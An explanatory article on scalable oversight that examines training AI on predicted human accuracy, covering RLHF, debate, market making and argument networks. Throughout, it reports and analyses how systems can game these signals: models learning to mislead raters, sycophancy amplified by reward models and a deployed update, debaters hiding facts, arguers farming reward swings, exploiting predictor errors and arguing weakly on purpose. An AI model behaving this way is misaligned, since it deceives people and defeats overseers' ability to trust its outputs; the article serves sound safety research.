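# Predicted human performance as a training signal in scalable oversight, and how it can be gamed

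## What is predicted human performance, and why train on it?

Predicted human performance is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to answer a question correctly. Some proposals would train AI systems on such estimates, or on the results of real tests, so that a system scores well when people answer correctly with its help. These proposals are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. In this literature, a judge is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose answers or ratings supervise the system in training. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

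Researchers have hardly tested the idea directly. The experiments in this section involve systems trained on people's ratings, or people answering questions with AI help, and they apply to it mostly by analogy.

### Training on human ratings

Reward is the number that a training procedure is designed to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model therefore tends to acquire whatever habits raise its reward.

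For many tasks no formula supplies the number. A unit test can check a program, but nothing comparable checks whether an explanation is honest, so developers turned to human opinion. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks into three parts: collect people's preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimise the system against the reward model while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, since their absolute scores tend to be inconsistent. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and its training minimises

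−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where y is the response that the person preferred, y′ is the other one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts a difference in scores into a probability. If y scores one point above y′, the reward model is in effect giving a probability of about 73% that the person prefers y. So a reward model is already a forecaster of human behaviour. It exists mainly to save money: as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it minimises the need for direct human input.

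Problems arise when the judge knows less than the system. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether an output is correct, whether a human rater with limited time approves of it, and how it is scored by a reward model that imitates such raters. Training directly optimizes only the reward model's score. They reported that after RLHF, people's approval of a model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

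That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that, in the reading-comprehension task, the reward model never saw the story that the questions were about. The model being trained saw a version cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so on those questions it could only learn to sound right. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and also moved to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the original effect. They did not rerun the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

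Better evidence comes from work on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm what the user already believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts the average agreeing response outscored the average correcting one. They then had a model write N responses and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, larger N meant more agreement with the false belief; on the remaining prompts it meant less. Their theory gives the same picture. Under light optimisation, the change in how often a model agrees is approximately

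β × Cov(agreement, reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes and the covariance runs over the responses the model would have given beforehand. Optimisation magnifies whatever tilt the reward already has. On most prompts that tilt was towards the truth, so ratings do carry information about correctness. But a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to mark the correction down, and shared misconceptions should be more common on questions that raters find hard.

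Something similar happened in a deployed product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update. The update included several changes, and OpenAI thinks the clicks probably contributed. The clicks were users' reactions to their own conversations, not comparisons made by paid raters.

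Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make up for the judge's ignorance. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise it. But the reward is still the judge's verdict. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues note that a debater on the wrong side is under pressure to present the most compelling evidence for the wrong answer. They see this as partly an advantage, because it brings out the strongest arguments available.

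### Three signals that are easy to confuse

A judge's verdict, the judge's accuracy, and the judge's own skill at forecasting are three different things. In a hypothetical case, Ana has to predict on Monday whether the central bank will raise its interest rate on Thursday, and an AI system has put together some reading for her.

**A model can forecast what Ana will answer**, for example by giving an 80% chance that she will say yes. Anyone can check this forecast on Monday by asking her, and what the bank does on Thursday doesn't affect whether it was right. RLHF's reward model makes this kind of forecast because it predicts a person's choice.

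A **forecast of whether Ana's answer will be correct** comes from a model called a performance predictor, and the probability it gives is Ana's predicted accuracy. Checking the forecast requires an answer key, the correct answers used to mark a person's answers, which in this case arrives on Thursday. Suppose the performance predictor gives a rise a 60% chance and predicts that Ana is guessing, with an 80% chance of guessing yes. Her predicted accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Now suppose she has learned something from her reading, so that she would say yes with probability 0.9 if a rise is coming and 0.65 if it is not. Her predicted accuracy increases to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.68. A forecast of her answer alone would miss this improvement, because the chance that she says yes is still 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.8.

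**In a test of how well Ana forecasts**, she puts the chance that the bank raises the rate at 70%, and on Thursday an examiner marks her forecast by its squared error, which measures how far it was from what happened. She gets 0.09 if the bank raises the rate and 0.49 if it does not (lower is better). Over many such questions, the marks measure her judgement about the world, and no model has to predict anything about her.

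The forecasts of Ana's answer and of its correctness are easy to confuse because they are equivalent when the correct answer is already known. If the correct answer is yes and a model gives an 80% chance that Ana will say yes, then her predicted accuracy is also 80%. But training on them has different effects. Rewarding the system when Ana says yes pushes it to get a yes from her even when yes is wrong, whereas rewarding it when she is correct pushes it towards the answer in the key.

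### Why reward correct answers?

This difference in incentives is the reason to train on predicted human performance. A system trained on approval can raise its reward by convincing people of a falsehood just as much as by convincing them of a truth. If the system is instead rewarded when people answer correctly, a convincing falsehood lowers its reward, and the obvious way to raise it is to inform people, for example by pointing Ana to the bank's last statement or to an argument she had overlooked. The literature calls a system with this job an (epistemic) helper, meaning one that improves a person's answers instead of trying to win their agreement.

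Such a system should gain by informing Ana, but it can also gain without informing her, because she can answer accurately without understanding why. If she trusts the system, a bare "say yes" earns as much reward as a careful explanation, provided that yes is correct. The reward would also rise if the questions became easier, so the system could game it without helping anyone.

An obvious objection is that scoring people's answers requires an answer key, and a developer who has one could train the system to give the correct answers without involving people. The natural reply is that a system trained to inform people on questions with known answers might also inform them on questions that have no answer key, which are the questions scalable oversight is about. None of the experiments described here tests whether this happens.

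Developers might train on predicted accuracy instead of real test results for the same reason they use reward models. Testing people is slow and expensive, and training requires a great many ratings, which a performance predictor could supply immediately. Training on its predictions would also recreate the gap that Wen and colleagues describe, this time between predicted and actual accuracy. The system would be trained to raise the predictor's estimate of Ana's accuracy, and her actual accuracy would rise only as far as that estimate is correct.

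### Measuring people with AI help

Researchers need to measure how well people do with assistance before they can predict it. The standard design is the sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model using the oversight technique under study, without expert help. Experts grade the results only at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in when overseeing a system more capable than any human, except that in the experiment experts can still check the results.

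Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in which the technique was simply to chat with the model. Participants worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions running up to professional level, and on QuALITY, which has questions about stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept them from reading a story all the way through.

| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
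| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 93.5% |

The result was encouraging, but the paper gives several qualifications. Dataset labels stood in for the experts. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which real overseers of a stronger system could not. Each task had five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided. The assisted and unassisted rounds also used different samples of 100 questions, so the gains of 18 and 28 points only approximate uplift, the field's term for a person's accuracy with help minus their accuracy without it on the same questions. Participants' confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their actual accuracy. The experiment is direct evidence that people's accuracy with assistance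 can be measured, but because the model stayed fixed throughout, it doesn't show what happens when a system trains on that measurement.

Later work has been less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and found that on MMLU, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. That fits a strategy of answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest, which stops helping once the model knows everything you do. In their own study, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (a constructed language), first alone and then after talking to a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Despite the 16-point uplift, participants would have done better by copying the model's answer every time. Uplift is therefore a poor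 measure of oversight unless the model's own score is reported alongside it.

Combining human and AI judgments can be more accurate than using either alone, under some conditions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. An AI rater was right on 87.7% of them and individual people on 75.1%. The researchers kept the AI's rating where the AI was confident in it and took a majority vote of people on the rest, so the routing did not use a forecast of human accuracy. This combination was right on 89.3% of the sentences, or 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

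The sandwich design is still used. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts steer a model that writes software requirements, and an expert who takes no part in the writing serves as evaluator.

The finding that most complicates predicting human performance comes from the last round of the DeepMind study. By then the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped them on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. A performance predictor fitted to the earlier rounds would have wrongly forecast that the assistance would still help.

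## Which proposals would reward a system for how well people answer?

Four proposals posted on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum would train AI systems on people's answers or on forecasts of those answers. Two reward a system when people become more accurate. The other two train on what people will believe or agree with, and rely on the rest of the procedure to keep that close to the truth. All four are theoretical arguments. Researchers later tried a version of one proposal on language models, and they have often tested debate, which two of the proposals try to improve on. Those experiments provide evidence about the proposals only by analogy, because none of them trained a system on people's accuracy.

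### An oracle that makes people's beliefs accurate

Stuart Armstrong's *Oracle AI* suggests rewarding an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, for making people's beliefs about the question as accurate as possible while leaving their values almost unchanged. The danger is that an oracle will mislead the people who consult it if that serves its goal. Requiring strictly accurate answers may produce useless ones, such as a list of the positions of atoms. Scoring answers by people's reactions instead gives the oracle a reason to manipulate them, so Armstrong specifies which reaction to reward.

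One proposal concerns an isolated oracle that receives a single question. A person reads its answer and forms a belief, and the oracle does well if that belief is accurate and the person still wants roughly what they wanted before.

The condition on values prevents the oracle from earning reward by changing what a person cares about. Suppose Ana asks whether she would be happy if she moved to the coast. The oracle could tell her what life there is like, or it could persuade her to care more about sea air than about her friends, so that "yes" becomes an accurate belief. Without the condition, both answers would earn full reward.

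Nobody knows how to write the condition down, as Armstrong acknowledges. He offers the idea partly as a reason to suspect that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart, since a safe oracle would otherwise be easy to build. One reader gave the usual distinction, that beliefs are a person's map of the world and values are what the person wants the world to be like, but doubted that most people's values are stable. Another asked whether the proposal assumes that human values never change. The reply was that they have changed very little compared with the range of possible values. That would justify a rule against drastic changes in values, but it doesn't help with small shifts, which a persuasive system could probably use to achieve a lot.

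Armstrong's proposal spares the designer from defining what makes the oracle's own words accurate. Someone still has to score the person's belief against a known correct answer, so the proposal works most naturally for questions whose answers later events will reveal.

### Splitting debate between two systems

A LessWrong post from July 2020 proposes a similar reward in response to a problem with debate. It treats debate as a way to find out what people value when they can't simply say. Two debaters argue for rival solutions to a problem, and the judge's verdict becomes training data for a model that predicts people's preferences. The post objects that rewarding the winner favours whoever is more convincing. Instead of working out what the judge would want and then arguing for it as a separate step, a debater looks for whichever solution it can most easily talk the judge into.

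The post illustrates this with a debate about whether to go on holiday to Bali or Alaska. The traveller has no passport for Bali but could get one quickly. The debater for Bali doesn't mention the passport because doing so would invite a counter-argument, although the traveller would be better off knowing.

Debate's designers try to contain the problem by letting each side cross-examine the other and expose its deceptions. The post's author would prefer to remove the incentive, by giving debate's two jobs to different systems:

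- An **option generator** proposes solutions. Developers train it on many questions about values that people have answered, and it learns to predict what a person would propose or pick. It should not interact with the people it predicts, and ideally it has no means of influencing their values.
- An **epistemic helper** talks to the person, who then chooses. Its reward depends on how much it helped the person to reason, whichever option the person prefers.

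A person who can already judge the options doesn't need the helper. And a good enough helper might let people find solutions themselves, without the generator.

It is hard to measure how much the helper helped. If developers trained it on people's ratings of whether its remarks were insightful, or whether they feel they understand the world better, it would learn to produce the feeling of being helped, so this would be training on approval again. The post also suggests testing whether the person has become more capable. People could predict events, either in the real world or in a simulation, or look for solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. They could also predict how happy something will make them, or how other people will rate it. The author worries that predictions of one's own happiness may be self-fulfilling. A traveller who expects to love Bali may love it partly for that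 reason, so a helper could score well just by raising her expectations.

Marking Ana's interest-rate forecast on Thursday would be a test of the first kind. Its advantage is that neither Ana nor the helper can do much to change the answer. But it is some distance from the post's original aim of helping people discover what they value. A helper that makes Ana better at predicting central banks may not help her choose between two careers, and no test on the list measures whether she chose well.

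The author admits having no good proposal for building a helper. It might behave like a therapist or a teacher, or draw diagrams of how things could turn out. The author also worries that the helper could paralyse people with considerations when they want a clear recommendation. A time limit on the test would penalise this, but without one the test might reward it. Readers of the post raised the problem that a helper scored this way might influence which predictions people make.

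In a closing note, the author says they have since found a more refined version of the idea. That version is almost certainly market making, since the page for that proposal lists the post among those that link to it.

### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) also separates a model that predicts people from a model that talks to them. The predictor forecasts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The arguer writes arguments meant to move the person's view as far as possible from that forecast. The two models take turns until the forecasts stop changing. Developers then discard the arguer and keep the predictor, which should by then give the answer the person would reach after seeing all the relevant information.

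Suppose the question is whether the central bank will raise its rate, and the predictor first forecasts that Ana's final estimate will be a 60% chance of a rise. The arguer writes that the bank's last statement all but ruled out a rise. After reading this, the predictor lowers its forecast to 25%, and the arguer receives a reward equal to the size of the change, 0.35. Two more rounds might go as follows.

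| Round | The arguer's argument | Forecast before | Forecast after | Arguer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank's last statement all but ruled out a rise | 60% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 2 | Inflation has jumped since that statement | 25% | 45% | 0.20 |
| 3 | The inflation figures may be revised downwards | 45% | 43% | 0.02 |

The forecasts have almost stopped changing, so Ana reads all three arguments and gives her own estimate, 40%. The predictor's loss at each step depends on how far its forecast was from her 40%. With enough training, its first forecast should be about 40%, because it has learned how the arguments will affect her estimate. The arguments then barely change the forecast, so the arguer gets almost no reward.

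The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Suppose a "yes" share costs 60 cents, a "no" share costs 40 cents, and a trader can cut the event's probability to 25%. If she buys "no" shares before doing so, each has a 75% chance of paying $1. Her expected profit is 35 cents a share, which matches the arguer's reward in round 1. If the price is stable even though such traders exist, it must already reflect whatever they could do. Hubinger replaces the event with a person's opinion and the manipulation with arguments. A stable forecast is then an estimate of what the person would think after hearing every argument for and against.

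Market making therefore trains a forecast of Ana's answer, not of whether she will be right, and it improves her accuracy only if good arguments tend to beat bad ones. Hubinger accepts that the process could instead settle on a falsehood that people find more convincing than the truth. He proposes saving a copy of the arguer with each argument it writes. In a later round, the arguer can question that copy, catch it in a contradiction and tell Ana about the lie. The forecast then swings back, which earns the arguer a large reward. This should discourage lying, but only when questioning can expose the lie.

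The arguer must also care only about the current round. One that planned ahead could swing the forecast back and forth in small steps and collect a reward for every swing. Hubinger notes a similar weakness in an older scheme by Katja Grace, which rewards a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano eventually judged that scheme unworkable because the liar would split the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger is more hopeful because he expects that detecting whether a model plans across several steps at all will be easier than detecting how far ahead it plans.

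He also argues that market making should get closer than debate to a person's considered view, because debate exposes the judge to the two most convincing positions, while market making covers every position that might convince her.

In a comment under the post, a reader raises the serious objection that debate may be able to settle much harder questions than market making. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers and the judge can only add two at a time. In debate, one side claims a total and a subtotal for each half of the list. The other side picks the half it disputes, and the first side splits that half again. After about ten splits they reach a single number, which the judge can check. In market making, the judge has to work out the total from the arguments herself, which takes 999 additions.

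Hubinger replied that arguments could quote the predictor's own forecasts. If the predictor is right about the sum of each half of the list, the judge has only one addition to check, and the same reasoning applies to each half, each quarter and so on down to single numbers. The commenter answered that the judge would then have to trust forecasts she can't verify. In arithmetic every claim can rest on a simpler one, but that isn't guaranteed in general, and two false forecasts could support each other. For example, 8 − 5 = 2 could be justified by 2 + 5 = 8, which could in turn be justified by 8 − 5 = 2. Both of them wanted to see experiments.

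*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a much simplified version of market making, with no training and no human judges. The same language model played both roles. As market maker it stated a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and as trader it wrote an argument to shift that probability. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last judgments on five sets of questions covering common misconceptions, general knowledge and ethics.

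Accuracy usually rose, but by widely varying amounts. The seven Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. The GPT and Llama families mostly gained between 1 and 5 points on average, but both lost about a point on questions about justice. Across 16 models and five question sets, accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations. The two gpt-oss models did worse on four of the five sets. The paper also reports accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although in some configurations debate improved more over its own starting point.

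This is weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. The market maker gave its own opinion, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can forecast what a person will conclude. The baseline was the model's first answer, and a model that reconsidered its answer several times might have gained as much. The stopping rule would also count 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as agreement, even though 0.4 and 0.6 fall on opposite sides of the line between yes and no.

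### Argument networks

In market making, a person gives a verdict on the whole question, whereas Tor Økland Barstad's *Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions* proposes asking people only about small pieces of the argument. Barstad intends the scheme for hypothetical superhuman systems, whose complete arguments people could not safely judge. He assumes that developers have programs that can predict, accurately and without overconfidence, how particular people will respond to a piece of an argument, and he acknowledges that this is a large assumption.

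The system under training has to submit its argument as a network of nodes. Each node contains either an assumption or one step of reasoning from stated assumptions to a conclusion, and other nodes can build on that conclusion. A node might hold one step of a proof that there is no largest prime, or a claim about what a few lines of code do. A reviewer looks at a single node, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about, and says whether the step holds. Barstad thinks a careful review could take 30 to 60 minutes, so people would review few nodes or none, and the programs would predict what they would have said.

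A scoring function combines the predictions into a score, which is the system's reward. Predicted agreement is an important input, especially agreement among reviewers who are hard to fool. The function can treat a step as suspicious if 1% of those reviewers would reject it, when fewer than 0.1% reject a typical step. It can also mark down ambiguous wording and long chains of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent steps that each have a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain holds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. A second independent chain to the same conclusion raises the chance that at least one holds to about 97%. Barstad suggests simulating this many times, allowing for steps that are likely to fail together.

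All of this still rewards what people would agree with. Barstad's main safeguard is to have the system argue both sides. Suppose it builds a high-scoring network for the claim that a program never deletes files, and another for the claim that the program sometimes does. At least one of the networks is misleading, so a high score from that scoring function is no reason to believe a claim. Barstad uses the term "wiggle room" for this freedom to get high scores for contradictory claims. Developers can measure it without knowing which claim is true.

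Rival systems do much of the checking. One system can take another's network, add nodes of its own, and earn a high score if the combined network supports contradictory conclusions, including one from the original. Other systems design the scoring functions, and they earn more when a function leaves little wiggle room but can still settle a wide range of questions. A designer could cheat by writing a function that gives high scores only to conclusions the designer favours, since such a function would never endorse both sides. Barstad would therefore restrict designers to a narrow family of functions built from approved parts, keep the code short, and hide the topic from parts that don't need it. If two functions from the same family endorse opposite conclusions, the family has too much wiggle room.

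Barstad acknowledges that low wiggle room does not prove that the conclusions are true. If most people share a mistaken assumption, a system may be able to build a convincing network for the false claim but not for the true one, so a function that favors the false claim would pass the test. The test also requires the system to try equally hard on both sides. If the system deliberately argued badly for one side, a poor function would look reliable, and Barstad leaves open how to prevent this. He also expects that low wiggle room may be achievable only in fields with little ambiguity, such as mathematics and computer science.

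Developers would also have to check the predictions against real people, which means showing those people text written by a system that may be trying to manipulate them. Barstad suggests having prediction programs bet against each other on how people will answer, and carrying out only the experiments that seem safe.

### Is it a problem that debate rewards convincing people?

The complaint behind the split-debate proposal is right about the incentive, but that incentive doesn't necessarily mislead judges. A false claim may be hard to defend against a competent opponent, so the judge may become more accurate even though neither debater is trying to inform anyone. The disagreement is therefore about whether judges give better verdicts after a debate than after hearing one side.

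The older experiments had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported gains when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. The advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too, so part of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found small effects or none when a weak judge could see everything.

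*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" that a developer would use in training. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, so the researchers could check every verdict against an answer key.

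They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
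| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no difference in two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct answers would be, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward.

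Based on only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that two conditions explain the difference between them. The critic must be better at spotting wrong answers than the judge is without a critic, and the judge must treat the critic's remarks as claims to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. The critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less when there was a critic, tending instead to summarise what each side had said. The size of the gains is also uncertain, since a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the largest Qwen model from 14.0 points to 7.3.

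These results only partly support the reply to the complaint. Debate can make a judge more accurate if the judge checks what it is told. But these models were not trained to win, the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and neither model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The pressure to be convincing was therefore much weaker than it would be after long training on verdicts. The judges were also models, and people might check more or less.

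In the successful pairings, when the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement, its verdict matched the one after a full debate 94–99% of the time. Almost all the benefit came from one independent check of the answer, and the argument added very little. A helper could provide that check without being rewarded for winning, but a developer would still need a way to reward it for being right.

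## How would the signal be specified?

To use people's accuracy as a training signal, a developer needs a reward formula, test conditions and an answer key, which is the hardest of the three to supply. The relevant experiments used language models in place of people, so their results apply to people only by analogy.

### Three rewards

Write a(q, h) for the chance that a person answers question q correctly after receiving help h, and a(q, 0) for the same person's chance without help. The question distribution D says how often each question comes up. The simplest reward is average accuracy, summed over all questions:

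Σ D(q) · a(q, h)

A developer could instead reward average uplift:

Σ D(q) · [a(q, h) − a(q, 0)]

Either reward can use a performance predictor's estimate, written â, in place of measured accuracy. The predicted version of uplift is

Σ D(q) · [â(q, h) − â(q, 0)]

While D stays fixed, accuracy and uplift usually favour the same help, because the system doesn't affect a(q, 0). They favour different help when the mix of questions changes. Suppose help raises Ana's accuracy from 56% to 68% on forecasts about the central bank, and from 95% to 97% on questions about figures the bank has already published.

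| Share of questions that are forecasts | Average accuracy with help | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 7 points |
| 10% | 94.1% | 3 points |

The help is equally good in both rows. Accuracy rose only because the questions got easier, so rewarding accuracy gives a system an incentive to influence the questions. Uplift has a different weakness. If Ana relies on the system for a year and gets worse at forecasting alone, a(q, 0) falls and her uplift rises.

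Measuring either quantity takes many answers, because each answer shows only whether a person was right or wrong. To tell 68% accuracy from 56% with a margin of two standard errors, a developer needs about 130 answers with help and 130 without. Those roughly 260 answers provide one comparison, for one kind of help on one kind of question, and training requires a great many.

A predictor removes this cost but adds its own errors. Suppose a careful explanation would bring Ana to 68% and a confident summary to 62%, but the predictor estimates 66% for the explanation and 75% for the summary. Training will then favour the summary. Subtracting a baseline cancels errors that are the same with or without help, such as overrating Ana by five points in both cases. It doesn't cancel errors that depend on the help, and because the system chooses h, it will tend to settle on help that the predictor overrates.

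### Setting the test

A person's accuracy depends on who they are and what information and tools they have. If economists take the tests, the system will learn to leave out whatever economists already know, and Ana may not be able to follow. An average over many people can also hide harm to some of them. If help raises nine people's accuracy from 60% to 70% but lowers a tenth person's from 60% to 30%, average accuracy still rises by six points.

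Time limits and tools also affect what kind of help is rewarded. A five-minute limit like the one Bowman and colleagues used favors a bare instruction such as "say yes" over an explanation that takes longer to read. If Ana can use a search engine in both conditions, her unaided accuracy goes up, and the uplift includes only what she could not have found herself. Developers also need to re-measure the baseline regularly. In the DeepMind study, raters' unaided accuracy rose between rounds, and a developer who had measured it only once could have credited the rise to the help.

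Someone also has to choose the questions in D. If a developer fixes them before training, the system can't alter them, but they may not resemble what people need to know, and they go out of date. Drawing questions from users' current conversations keeps the test relevant but gives the system a way to influence which questions are used. A compromise is to use questions that people asked before the system was released.

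Marking answers right or wrong throws away information about confidence. If help moves Ana from 55% to 95% confident in a rise that then happens, her answer was yes both times and the help earns nothing. If it moves her from 49% to 51%, her answer flips and the help earns full credit. Asking for a probability and marking it with a proper scoring rule avoids this. Under such a rule, stating one's true probability is best, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Squared error is an example. If Ana believes the chance is p and states s, she expects a penalty of

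(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when s = p. With a belief of 70%, honesty costs her 0.21 on average by her own lights, and claiming certainty costs 0.30. Help that only makes people surer of themselves therefore tends to lower the reward. But the term p(1 − p) remains however honest she is, and it is small for events that are nearly certain, so this reward too depends on which questions are asked.

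The predictor could be a separate model or part of the system it scores. Sharing one network takes less compute, but an update meant to improve the system's help could also inflate the predictor's forecasts. If the two are separate, the developer can train the predictor only on how well it forecasts real results and the system only on how well it helps. The system can still learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, so real people have to check the predictor's forecasts.

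How often they check is a trade-off between bias and noise. Suppose a developer tests real people on a random fraction ρ of cases. On the rest the reward is â, and on the tested cases it is

â + (result − â) / ρ

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average this equals the true accuracy a, even if the predictor is badly wrong. For the overrated summary, with â = 0.75 and one case in a hundred tested, the reward is 25.75 when Ana is right, −74.25 when she is wrong and 0.75 when nobody tests her. The average is 0.62, her actual accuracy, but training on numbers that jump around like this would be slow. More tests reduce the noise and cost more. The correction also fails if the system can tell which cases people will check.

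### Where would the answer key come from?

All of these formulas take for granted an answer key, which most of the questions in scalable oversight lack.

**Events that resolve later**, such as the central bank's decision, provide an answer key that no person has to write. The question must have a clear outcome that arrives soon enough to be useful and that neither Ana nor the system can bring about. Many important questions don't meet these conditions. A hidden flaw in a program may never cause a visible failure, and a forecast about the next decade can't be scored in time for training this year.

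A developer who doesn't want to wait for outcomes could use events that have already happened, but the system may remember how they turned out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. Some forecasts cluster at 0 and 1, which is consistent with the outcomes having leaked into training data. If the system remembers Thursday's decision, it can tell Ana the answer, and her high score doesn't show whether the system could help her with next month's decision.

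**Problems whose solutions are easy to check** avoid the wait. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them together, and running a program against a set of tests takes seconds. This assumes that the check covers what matters. A program can pass every test and still delete files in a situation that no test includes. People also least need a trustworthy helper on these problems, since they can check an answer wherever it came from.

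**Expert panels** can cover more subjects, including those where judgement matters. Using them assumes that the experts are right and that the system under training has not influenced them. Expert answer keys sometimes contain mistakes. Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give the example of a question from the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance exam. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, because rolling along a straight line of the same length would take three turns and bending the line into a circle adds one more. The person who set the question answered three, the ratio of the radii. A helper that correctly explained the problem to Ana would lose reward under that key.

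Random mistakes in a key do limited damage. If a key for yes-or-no questions is wrong a fraction e of the time, regardless of what Ana answers, a person with accuracy a will match it with probability

e + a(1 − 2e)

With e = 10%, raising Ana's accuracy by 10 points raises her mark by 8 points, so the signal is weaker but still rewards the truth. But experts' mistakes are unlikely to be random. When most of the panel shares a misconception about a question, the signal rewards that misconception, and adding more questions of the same kind will not average out the error.

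### Peer prediction

**Peer prediction** scores each participant by how well their answer helps predict other participants' answers, so it needs no answer key. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005, and economists have since developed many versions.

The rolling circle shows why the signal might work. Alice has worked out that the answer is four, and she guesses that Bob will say three because most people do. Bob says three and expects Alice to say three too. Alice predicted Bob's answer but he didn't predict hers, which suggests that she knows something he doesn't. Someone who doesn't understand geometry could reach that conclusion. In general, a person with more information can imitate a person with less, but not the other way round.

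This simple version is easy to cheat. Alice could predict Bob honestly and answer the question itself at random, which would make her impossible to predict. Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore hand the predictions to a third model, called the expert, although it can be much weaker than the participants. Alice's score is

log Pr(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log Pr(Bob's answer)

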